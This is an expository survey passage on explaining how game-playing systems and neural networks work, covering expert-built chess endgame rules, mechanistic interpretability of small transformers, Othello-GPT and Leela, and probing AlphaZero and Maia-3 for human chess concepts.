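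The comparison also exposed a mistake in the table. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on a7, while Black has a king on a1 and a rook on b8. The pawn can take the rook and become a queen, but this leaves Black with no legal move and not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. The table's builders had counted the position as a win. An exhaustive calculation can still start from a wrong assumption, and Shapiro noticed this one because he had an independent account to compare with the table.

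Shapiro estimated that the expert's structure supplied 84% of the information in the finished solution. Once the problem had been divided up, 61 examples were enough to learn a perfect set of trees. He then gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the structure and generated 66 trees, which were right about 72% of the time on average, compared with 62% for always answering "White wins". He warned, though, that ID3 may have performed worse because it was given all the features at once.

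Michie and Johnston had expected a loss of performance, and it turned out to be small. The unstructured trees took 15.5% less computation to run, and both kinds of tree classified every position correctly.

The evidence that people understood the structured rules is weaker. Shapiro rated the trees for "brain-compatibility" himself, and his rating doesn't show whether players could use the rules to classify new positions. He says he knew nothing about the ending at the start and could later discuss it with Kopec on equal terms. But he had spent ten weeks building the rules, which teaches much more than reading them.

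The program's explanation could be wrong even when its answer was correct. In two positions where White was already in checkmate, the program correctly answered that White did not win, but it used rules about other threats to get there. Kopec and Shapiro were not worried at first, since experts don't look for a rare checkmate when they classify such an ending. But the mistake would matter to someone learning from the program's explanations, and checking results against a tablebase could never reveal it.

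Having a tablebase during development could even make the rules less readable. Shapiro had one for his other test case, king and pawn against king. Whenever the rules misclassified a position, he could adjust the definition of a feature until the error disappeared, and the definitions became hard to follow. In the endgame with the pawn on a7, he had to keep each feature close to Kopec's description because Kopec would diagnose any failures.

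### From judging positions to playing them

Knowing that a position is won doesn't tell a player how to win it. Ivan Bratko, a strong chess player who worked with Michie's group, produced a playing strategy for king and rook against king. He entered rules into a program, revised and checked them there, and translated the result back into English. The strategy amounts to a list of priorities:

1. Never cause stalemate or leave the rook where Black can take it.
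2. If you can force checkmate in two moves, do so.
3. Otherwise, use the rook to shrink the area open to the enemy king.
4. Otherwise, bring your own king closer.
5. Otherwise, make a waiting move that keeps what you have gained.
6. Otherwise, place the rook between the two kings.

This strategy fits the human window well because a player has six items to remember and only a few moves to calculate. Michie and Johnston thought a child could learn the list and play the ending as skilfully as a master. Niblett confirmed with a mechanical proof that the strategy is correct, but the proof does not show whether children can follow it.

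Adding a knight to Black's side made the same approach much harder. Bratko's first strategy for defending with king and knight against king and rook contained errors, and Niblett showed that the second was also incorrect. Niblett concluded that trying to reach a correct strategy in this way led to a system that was difficult to modify and "conceptually opaque". The building blocks were still human chess ideas, but there were too many exceptions to fit into a plan a person could follow.

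Guid, Možina and colleagues (2010), in *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases*, had more success with bishop and knight against a lone king, a notoriously difficult checkmate. A chess expert explained cases that the current rules got wrong, and the learning program used those explanations in its next attempt. The result was a set of textbook instructions built around intermediate goals, which chess teachers judged suitable for teaching. Their judgment is better evidence than the builders' own opinion, but a trial comparing students who learned the checkmate with and without the instructions would be stronger.

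All these repairs depend on an expert who can say which ideas matter. Shapiro proposed rook and pawn against rook as the next test because experts might be unable to do this for that ending. Roycroft had assured him that the greatest experts could not explain it adequately or play it with reliable accuracy. Tablebases now cover endings with seven pieces, some of which take more than 500 moves to win. A player can look up every move of such a win, but an expert asked to divide it into familiar stages would have far less knowledge to draw on than Kopec had for the ending with a pawn on a7.

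## How long are the explanations found inside neural networks?

Shapiro could read his chess rules because Kopec had supplied the ideas in them. No expert supplies the ideas in a neural network, so researchers have to recover its rules from its weights and activations. The explanations they have found range from a few lines of trigonometry to thousands of separate rules.

### Recovering a mechanism

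Most of the networks studied this way are transformers. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as the words of a sentence or the squares of a chessboard, and keeps a separate list of activations for each piece. Ordinary units, usually called neurons, work on one piece at a time, while attention heads carry information between pieces.

Researchers usually start by looking for features. If they know which property they want, they can train a probe, a small model that tries to predict the property from the network's activations. A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of property, as it did with Othello-GPT. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip opposing discs by trapping them in a line. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the network learned to predict legal moves from the move lists of 20 million random games, without ever receiving a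 picture of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that simple probes for "black", "white" and "empty" made errors on more than 20% of squares. Later probes of the same kind looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and were over 99% accurate. The network represented the board relative to the player about to move, so describing it in those terms gave a simpler explanation.

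The next step is to trace which features influence which others. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off parts of it and see whether the output changes as expected. In a subtler test, called activation patching, they run the network on two similar inputs and copy one activation from the second run into the first. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information the network used. A probe alone can't show this, because a network may contain information it never uses.

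### More features than neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the activations instead of its own neuron.

Two neurons can hold three features this way. With the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, the features point at 0°, 120° and 240°. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. Ignoring negative measurements gives the right answer. But when the first two features are both present with strength 1, measuring along either one's direction gives only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works best when few features are present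 at once.

Superposition lengthens an explanation because the reader needs a dictionary showing which combination of neurons represents each feature. Researchers often build this dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. The dictionary's entries have no labels, so someone still has to work out what each one means, and training the autoencoder again may produce different entries.

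### Addition by rotation

The best-known short explanation is of a small transformer that adds numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It memorized those answers first, and began to answer nearly all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. It has about 227,000 weights, many more than the number of possible questions.

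Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as turns around a circle. For each of five frequencies *k*, it does the following:

1. Convert *a* and *b* into the angles 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113, represented by their sines and cosines.
2. Combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. Score every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.

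The network then adds the scores for the five frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total. It needs no separate step for the remainder, because 150 and 37 fall at the same point on the circle.

One frequency would be risky because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. With equal weights, this is how an answer that is wrong by 8 fares on the network's five frequencies:

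| Frequency | Right answer | Answer wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A formula built from the five frequencies reproduces 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five from the outputs made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else made it perform slightly better. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas without changing the network's accuracy.

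Predicting the network's answers requires no trigonometry. The rule "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" predicts them almost perfectly, but the network doesn't work that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and say an explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. The subtraction rule has only behavioural faithfulness, so an explanation can pass a test of simulatability and still misdescribe the mechanism.

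The rotation account took a great deal of manual work for one small network, and it may not hold for every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same kind of addition.

### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

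Large language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text, can also do arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of them do it, concentrating on Llama3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. They gave it problems such as 226 − 68, with every number and answer between 0 and 1,000, and used activation patching to find the parts of the model that mattered. These parts formed a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

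Inside the circuit, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to do most of the computation for one arithmetic operation. Many of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others depend on simpler properties, such as whether the first number is even. The combined effect of many rules gives 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though no single rule does.

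Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to types of rule that a person can recognise. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the rule, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy would make sense if several rules support each answer.

In short, the model combines many rough rules about ranges and remainders. But a reader can't use this short summary to predict which problems the model will get wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems it answered incorrectly than to those it answered correctly, but their combined contribution towards the right answer was slightly weaker. Predicting a mistake would therefore require adding up thousands of contributions separately for each operation, since about 45% of the important neurons for one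 operation were not important for the others.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves and warn that this may have imposed human ideas on the model. They also note that these models process a number such as 226 as one unit. A model that processes digits separately could learn a method closer to school arithmetic.

### One rule for people, a thousand patterns for a network

Othello is a fairer comparison because its rule for legal moves is short. A player may move to an empty square if a straight or diagonal line of opposing discs starts next to it and ends at one of the player's own discs. Othello-GPT seems to store this rule in pieces. A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, counts 1,036 board patterns that can make a particular move legal and finds 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Single-move neurons in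 three of the network's eight layers cover 75.2% of the patterns.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree uses at most four tests of the board, fewer than the seven Shapiro thought people could manage. In one layer of 2,048 neurons, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913. A person could easily read any one of these trees but couldn't keep all 913 in mind, and the trees for the other 1,135 neurons explained less of the variation.

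The trees also leave out part of the mechanism. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern that made a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons mattered for their own pattern, but in most cases the network still identified the move as legal to some extent by other means.

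The network may not have been able to use a shorter method. The 2024 report notes that people update their picture of the board one move at a time, which a transformer can't do because it has only a fixed number of layers. A reader of the report commented that the network also can't use its finished picture of an earlier board to work out the current one. It has to rely on partial results, which may favour many approximate rules over one exact procedure. The same reader doubted that a general pattern check would save much, since the network would still have to apply it to every square.

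### Does Leela look ahead?

A chess network could in principle rely entirely on rules of this kind. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero also considers future moves without tree search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

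Leela keeps separate activations for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could patch the squares one at a time. They found that the destination of White's second move, h4 in this puzzle, was unusually important to the choice of the first move. Patching that square in a late-middle layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%, compared with about 37% for the most influential of the ordinary squares. One attention head often carried information from the later destination back to the earlier one, and a probe could identify White's second move with 92% accuracy.

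These experiments show that Leela uses information about future moves in difficult puzzles, but they do not identify the steps of an algorithm. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of information up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. The network's look-ahead also included more than one line of play and varied greatly with the position, so a full description would have to account for that variation.

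"Leela looks ahead" is a short explanation and, for these puzzles, well supported, but it can still lead to wrong predictions. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles, nearly half ending in checkmate, in which a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. The signs of look-ahead were still present, so a reader who knew only about the look-ahead would have expected Leela to solve all of these puzzles. The later layers tended to favour safer moves, and changing the activations to weaken this preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

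### Half a million chess features

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) attempted a much fuller account of a larger Leela network. In each of its 15 layers, they learned 16,384 features to replace the neurons and another 16,384 to replace the attention heads, or 491,520 in total. Up to 30 features of each kind can be active on each square in each layer, so a single position can involve up to 57,600 activations.

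No one could read all of that, so in their case study Lin and colleagues kept only the 200 features with the most influence on a given move. The explanation of one move is little help with another. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in a position overlapped by only about 7%.

Lin and colleagues' main example is a position where White's queen can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The researchers traced this low figure partly to a feature that detects White's own pawns. Switching the feature off on g2, a square with no obvious connection to the checkmate, raised the queen move to 90.6%. Removing the pawn itself had almost the same effect. The explanation helped locate a flaw, though finding it took a detailed study of one position.

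Three chess players scored samples of features and neurons from 1 to 5. Consistency meant how much the activating positions had in common, and complexity was how complicated the pattern appeared:

| Item scored | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Features replacing neurons | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Features replacing attention heads | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Original neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The extracted features made much more sense to the players than the neurons did, as expected under superposition. Each feature also seemed fairly simple, so most of the difficulty appears to come from how many there are. However, there were only three players, and one had a rating of only about 1,000.

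Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for 21 example features and checked them against positions. When a feature was active, its rule held between 64.5% and 100% of the time. But features were often inactive where their rules held, and one was active on only 1.7% of the squares that fitted its rule. They suggest that such features respond to narrower situations than the rules describe, in which case accurate labels would be longer. Because they chose the examples, the check cannot show what share of the half-million features can be described this way. The replacement features also fail to reproduce some of the original computation, including close to 40% of the variation in the worst layers.

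### Tracing and simplifying language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar method on the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they replaced the model's neurons with a dictionary of 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influenced one another and the output. For 36 + 59, the graph showed one path estimating the total and another working out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore successes, and even these omit much of the computation.

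OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then removed every part that a given task did not need. One circuit, which determines whether quoted text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark, has just 12 parts and nine connections. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. However, a sparse model needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. The circuits also explain only the sparse models, and ordinary models may or may not use the same methods.

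### What a shorter account gives up

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the trade-off between length and accuracy by turning explanations into proofs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a list, then proved a minimum accuracy for each one. The longest proof runs the network on every possible input, which is about 16.8 million cases for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. This proof gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network works.

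Writing a shorter proof requires some understanding of the mechanism, because the proof has to cover many inputs at once. For example, if an attention head reliably picks out the larger number, the proof can rely on that fact instead of checking each pair. But a real network only approximates such a rule, and the proof must allow for the worst effect of every small deviation. Shorter proofs therefore tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than the network had. Proofs based on explanations that matched the network more closely guaranteed higher accuracy for their length.

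The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern to them. Each could be harmless, but unless a proof covered each one separately, it had to allow for all of them pushing the result in the same direction. The rest of a network can cause this problem even when the main mechanism is simple. These were tiny networks with a known task, and the problem could be much worse in a language model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that people should not expect large networks to have short mechanistic explanations. They compare these networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour people cannot reduce to a few simple rules about the parts. A terabyte-sized model probably contains too much detail for an explanation a person could grasp. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's representations than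 start from its neurons and circuits.

The addition network's 227,000 weights carry out a procedure that fits on half a page, so size alone doesn't prove that an explanation must be long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more broadly that a network that succeeds on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that these regularities make a shorter description possible. They conjecture that people can understand the procedures such networks learn, and regard this as a condition for the field to succeed.

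But a shorter description may still be no easier to understand, as they acknowledge, giving a compressed computer file as an example. Othello also poses a problem for the optimistic view, because the game has a one-sentence rule for legal moves and the network appears to have learned hundreds of fragments instead. A better reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott may be that people can use an incomplete explanation. Sandmann and colleagues recovered most of the lost puzzle solutions with only a rough idea of Leela's preference for safety, although that idea isn't enough to predict Leela's next move in an ordinary game.

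## Which human concepts do game-playing networks learn on their own?

Researchers who can't explain a whole network can still test whether it represents a particular human concept. AlphaZero suits this test because it learned chess entirely from its own games. If its activations track an idea such as king safety, then that idea lies in M∩H, the overlap between machine and human knowledge, and AlphaZero did not learn it by imitating people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for more than a hundred such concepts.

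### How a probe works

Suppose the concept is "the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move". Probing for it takes five steps:

1. Write a short program that labels chess positions "yes" or "no" for this concept.
2. Run the network on those positions and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a simple model that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Test the model on positions it has not seen.
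5. Repeat the procedure on something that should not contain the concept, and compare the scores.

McGrath and colleagues used linear probes. A probe multiplies each activation *zᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds the results to a constant *b*. For a concept that takes a range of values, such as a score for king safety, this sum is the prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts the sum into a probability. Fitting the probe means finding the weights that minimise

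average squared error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, a probe could fit patterns that exist only by chance in its training positions, because each layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations.

The positions came from 100,000 recorded human games. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average),

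so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that 50% correct scored 0.

A linear probe is deliberately weak. The board contains all the information needed to work out any of these concepts, so a powerful enough probe could compute them itself and would succeed with any network. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the network's activations, so a high score suggests that the network has already done most of the computation.

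As controls, McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the raw description of the board and to a network with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than both, training must have made the concept easier to read. They also replaced the labels with random numbers, and the probes scored zero everywhere.

### When and where concepts appeared in AlphaZero

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates a position by adding up scores for features such as material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and pawn arrangements. They fitted separate probes to each of the network's 20 layers and to copies saved during a million steps of training.

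For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. The longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), gives an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer onwards, once training reached 64,000 steps. A second training run produced much the same results.

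The score for checkmate threats kept rising throughout the network. Detecting such a threat requires accounting for the opponent's possible replies, so the network must look ahead at least one move before the tree search begins. Jenner and colleagues later found signs of longer look-ahead in Leela.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. In one test, they used only the difference between the two players in the number of each type of piece. After about 128,000 training steps, the best-fitting piece values approached the ones people use. When they used broader concepts, material began to help predict the output at 2,000 steps, while king safety, mobility and threats became important much later.

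The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the study, saw a similar order in the games when he compared versions of AlphaZero from different points in training. He did this before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, that the version at 32,000 had a solid one, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety.

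### A different history of openings

AlphaZero's choice of openings became less varied during training, while human players' choices became more varied over the centuries. The researchers measured variety with the formula ID3 uses for uncertainty, extended to more than two outcomes. White has 20 possible first moves, so choosing evenly among them gives log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. AlphaZero's policy output started there and fell to an average of 2.86 bits by the end of training. The figure for human play rose from 0.33 bits in games recorded between 1400 and 1800 to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

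This comparison is rough because the early human figure rests on just 135 games, mostly by fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record begins with random play. AlphaZero's training runs also differed from one another. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are a pawn move to a6 and the Berlin defence, which people long considered slightly worse and now regard as equally good. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin defence about 90% of the probability, while the other two gave the pawn move nearly as much. Networks and people can therefore share many concepts without preferring the same moves or learning them in the same order.

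### What the probes predicted badly

Some concepts were hard to read from AlphaZero at any layer. Many involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and a few scored close to zero at every layer. The network may not represent these concepts, or the probe may have failed to detect them. There are usually more pawns than other pieces on the board, so a probe may need many weights to account for them, and the penalty discourages using many weights.

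Stockfish's overall threat score was also fairly hard to predict, although probes did well on specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen. The overall score weights each threat by how much it matters. AlphaZero could represent the same threats but weight them differently, in which case a probe for the overall score would do badly.

Scores for threats and for parts of the material evaluation peaked in the early layers and then fell. The later layers may discard this information after using it, or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

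McGrath and colleagues also looked at the test positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. These errors reflect a difference between the two programs. Stockfish's score doesn't need to account for such captures, because its search continues until a series of captures is over. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through a series, so its network has to predict the result.

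A low score can therefore mean that the network lacks a concept, stores it in a complicated form, or uses a slightly different one, as an Othello network did.

### "Mine" and "yours" in Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves, with each of the 60 playable squares as a separate "word" and no information about which squares were next to each other. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

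Li and colleagues used linear probes to classify each square of Othello-GPT's board as "black", "white" or "empty". These probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes of a network with random weights. Two-layer probes misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% when the network's weights were random. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not in any simple linear form.

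In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". With these labels, a linear probe did slightly better than even a two-layer probe that looked for black and white.

The two sets of labels are related in a way that defeats a linear probe:

| Disc | Black to move | White to move |
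|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | yours |
| White | yours | mine |

Suppose a direction in the activations has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight on that direction can identify black discs. A linear probe can also read whose turn it is, but it can only add that to the disc's value, when the turn needs to reverse the value's sign. A two-layer probe can compute combinations of the two values in its first layer and add them up in its second.

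As a Boolean rule, "black" means (mine and Black to move) or (yours and White to move). This rule has four terms and the same form as the rule for species B among the amoebas, while "mine" has one term. For the network's purpose, its concept was simpler than the researchers' because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players.

The size of the original error fits this explanation. On average, about 47% of the squares were occupied. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc would get about half the discs wrong, or about 24% of the board. Li and colleagues' linear probes did only slightly better.

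People already had the words "mine" and "yours", and AlphaZero's designers had arranged its input from the point of view of the player to move. The concept had looked foreign because the researchers had asked about it in the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues warn that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They compare the problem to gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. In a network that calculates gravity, a researcher may find distance squared encoded directly, but distance itself only in a complicated form.

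Other networks also learn to represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it with very similar features.

### Whether the network uses the concept

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until their probe's output matched a different board. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could have led to that board.

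Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they pushed the activations in the "mine" direction for that square. They counted as errors any illegal moves among the network's top predictions and any legal moves it missed. Judged against the altered board, the network averaged 2.72 errors with its activations unchanged and 0.10 with the added vector.

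Even so, the board representation does not fully explain the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right set of moves in a layer before the whole board became readable. Changing the board representation still changed its endgame predictions as expected, so the network probably uses both the board and some shorter method.

McGrath and colleagues did not run such a test on AlphaZero, and they describe their results as correlations. A probe might detect some other property that usually accompanies the concept in human games. Testing the probe on new positions from the same collection can't reveal this, but testing it on positions from games that start with shuffled pieces might.

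Chess concepts are also hard to change one at a time. Suppose a black rook can capture White's queen, which stands between the rook and White's king. Moving the queen out of the rook's way would remove the threat to the queen but leave the king in check. Researchers could change the activations instead, as in Othello, but this might create a pattern the network never produces in normal play and make its later layers behave unpredictably.

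Another way to test whether a network uses a concept is to remove parts of the network. Litman (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, 2026) did this with Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) trained to predict the moves of human players. Maia-3 takes the players' Elo ratings as an input, so Litman could vary the skill level it imitated without changing its weights.

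He switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers whose heads had larger effects. For example, if switching off heads changed the score by 1 in layer 2 and by 3 in layer 6, the average would be (2 × 1 + 6 × 3)/4 = 5.

Raising the rating from 700 to 2,500 moved this average 0.88 of a layer deeper for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, known as forks. The shift was 0.40 for similar knight moves that only gave check and 0.34 for those that only attacked the queen. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in later layers became several times more influential as the rating rose.

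Blunders became less likely as the rating rose, yet their average depth also increased by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer, so the cause was not simply that Maia-3 became more confident in good moves. A map of where a network handles a concept may therefore apply only to the settings used to make it. These results come from one researcher and mainly from one size of network, and they depend on his own rules for identifying forks.

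### Concepts nobody thought to ask about

A probe is trained on labelled examples of a concept, so it can find only concepts that someone has thought to test. Othello-GPT also represents which discs have just flipped, which Nanda and colleagues discovered only because they thought to look for it. In AlphaZero, most probe scores levelled off or fell after the early layers, so McGrath and colleagues suspected that their list of concepts captured little of what the later layers add.

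Researchers also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. It approximates a layer's activations as a sum of recurring patterns, called factors, in amounts that are never negative. A person then looks at where each factor is active and tries to work out what it represents. Some factors were understandable, including ones related to the choice of move, but most factors in the later layers remained unexplained.

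Monroe and colleagues also named features only after finding them. They learned a dictionary of features for two of Maia-3's middle layers and examined the positions and squares where each was most active. The features were in arbitrary order, so they labelled the first 20 in each layer to avoid choosing only the best examples. Many were familiar, such as an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, a king in danger of checkmate on its back row, or a square where a piece can block an enemy pawn.

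Others were patterns that players rarely discuss. One feature marks an empty square next to a rook in the corner, and another marks an enemy pawn in the corner that stands in front of one of the player's own pawns and shelters the enemy king. Chess has no common names for these patterns, but a player can understand them from a short description.

Of the 38 labels in the paper, six are "not interpretable" and a seventh is "not fully interpretable". A few others join apparently unrelated things, such as queenside castling and a standoff between pawns on f6 and g7. Such a feature might combine two separate concepts, or it might represent a single one that the researchers did not recognise.

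Maia-3 learned from human games, so its familiar features are less surprising than AlphaZero's. Monroe and colleagues chose these layers partly because they seemed the easiest to interpret, and they call the findings preliminary. Their labels describe the positions where a feature is most active and may miss other things it responds to. AlphaZero can't have learned its concepts by imitating people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint of Schut and colleagues' study, describes a search for new concepts in AlphaZero that starts without labels.

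## How were unnamed concepts found in AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters?

Searching for concepts without labels requires some other evidence that a concept is present. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's choice of moves. If its tree search selects one continuation over another, there may be a reason for the choice that also applies in other positions. They looked for such reasons in the network's activations, without deciding beforehand what the reasons might be.

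Each candidate was a concept vector, a direction in the activations meant to represent one concept. The search produced far more candidates than anyone could examine, so Schut and her colleagues kept only vectors whose example positions could teach a weaker network and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters then tried to learn from examples of some of the remaining concepts.

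### From a preferred line to a vector

The positions came from 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself from a wide range of openings. The researchers kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, notes that both versions played better than any human. Moves that only the stronger version chose were therefore a reasonable place to look for M−H.

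In each position, they ran the tree search and compared the line AlphaZero chose, meaning the expected sequence of moves and replies, with clearly worse lines from the same tree. Some of the worse lines branched off at the first move and others a few moves later. Every position in a line has its own activations, and a concept vector *v* turns these into a score with a weighted sum, as a linear probe does, using its entries as the weights. The researchers looked for the vector that would

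minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … , subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every *t* and *j*.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations at step *t* of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is those at the same step of a worse line that branched off at step *j*. The condition requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the worse lines at every step. Minimising the sum pushes most entries of *v* to zero, as the penalty did in McGrath and colleagues' probes. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

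Suppose a network had only two activations, and they took these values:

| | Chosen line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Step 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

The first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps, while the second is lower at one step and higher at the other. The vector (0.5, 0), which gives no weight to the second activation, puts the chosen line ahead by exactly 1 each time, and no vector with a smaller sum can do that.

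The example requires a lead of 1 because a vector of zeros, which is useless, solves the formula as printed. It gives every position the same score, which satisfies "at least as high", and its sum is as small as possible. A working program must require a minimum lead or add a similar rule.

In the real problem, too, many different vectors could meet a single position's conditions, because there were at most a few dozen of them and a vector had 16,384 entries in each of the two layers the researchers searched. The sparsest of these vectors might not correspond to any idea. The researchers therefore searched 30,000 other positions from AlphaZero's games for ones where the same vector also put the chosen line ahead at every step. They call these positions prototypes.

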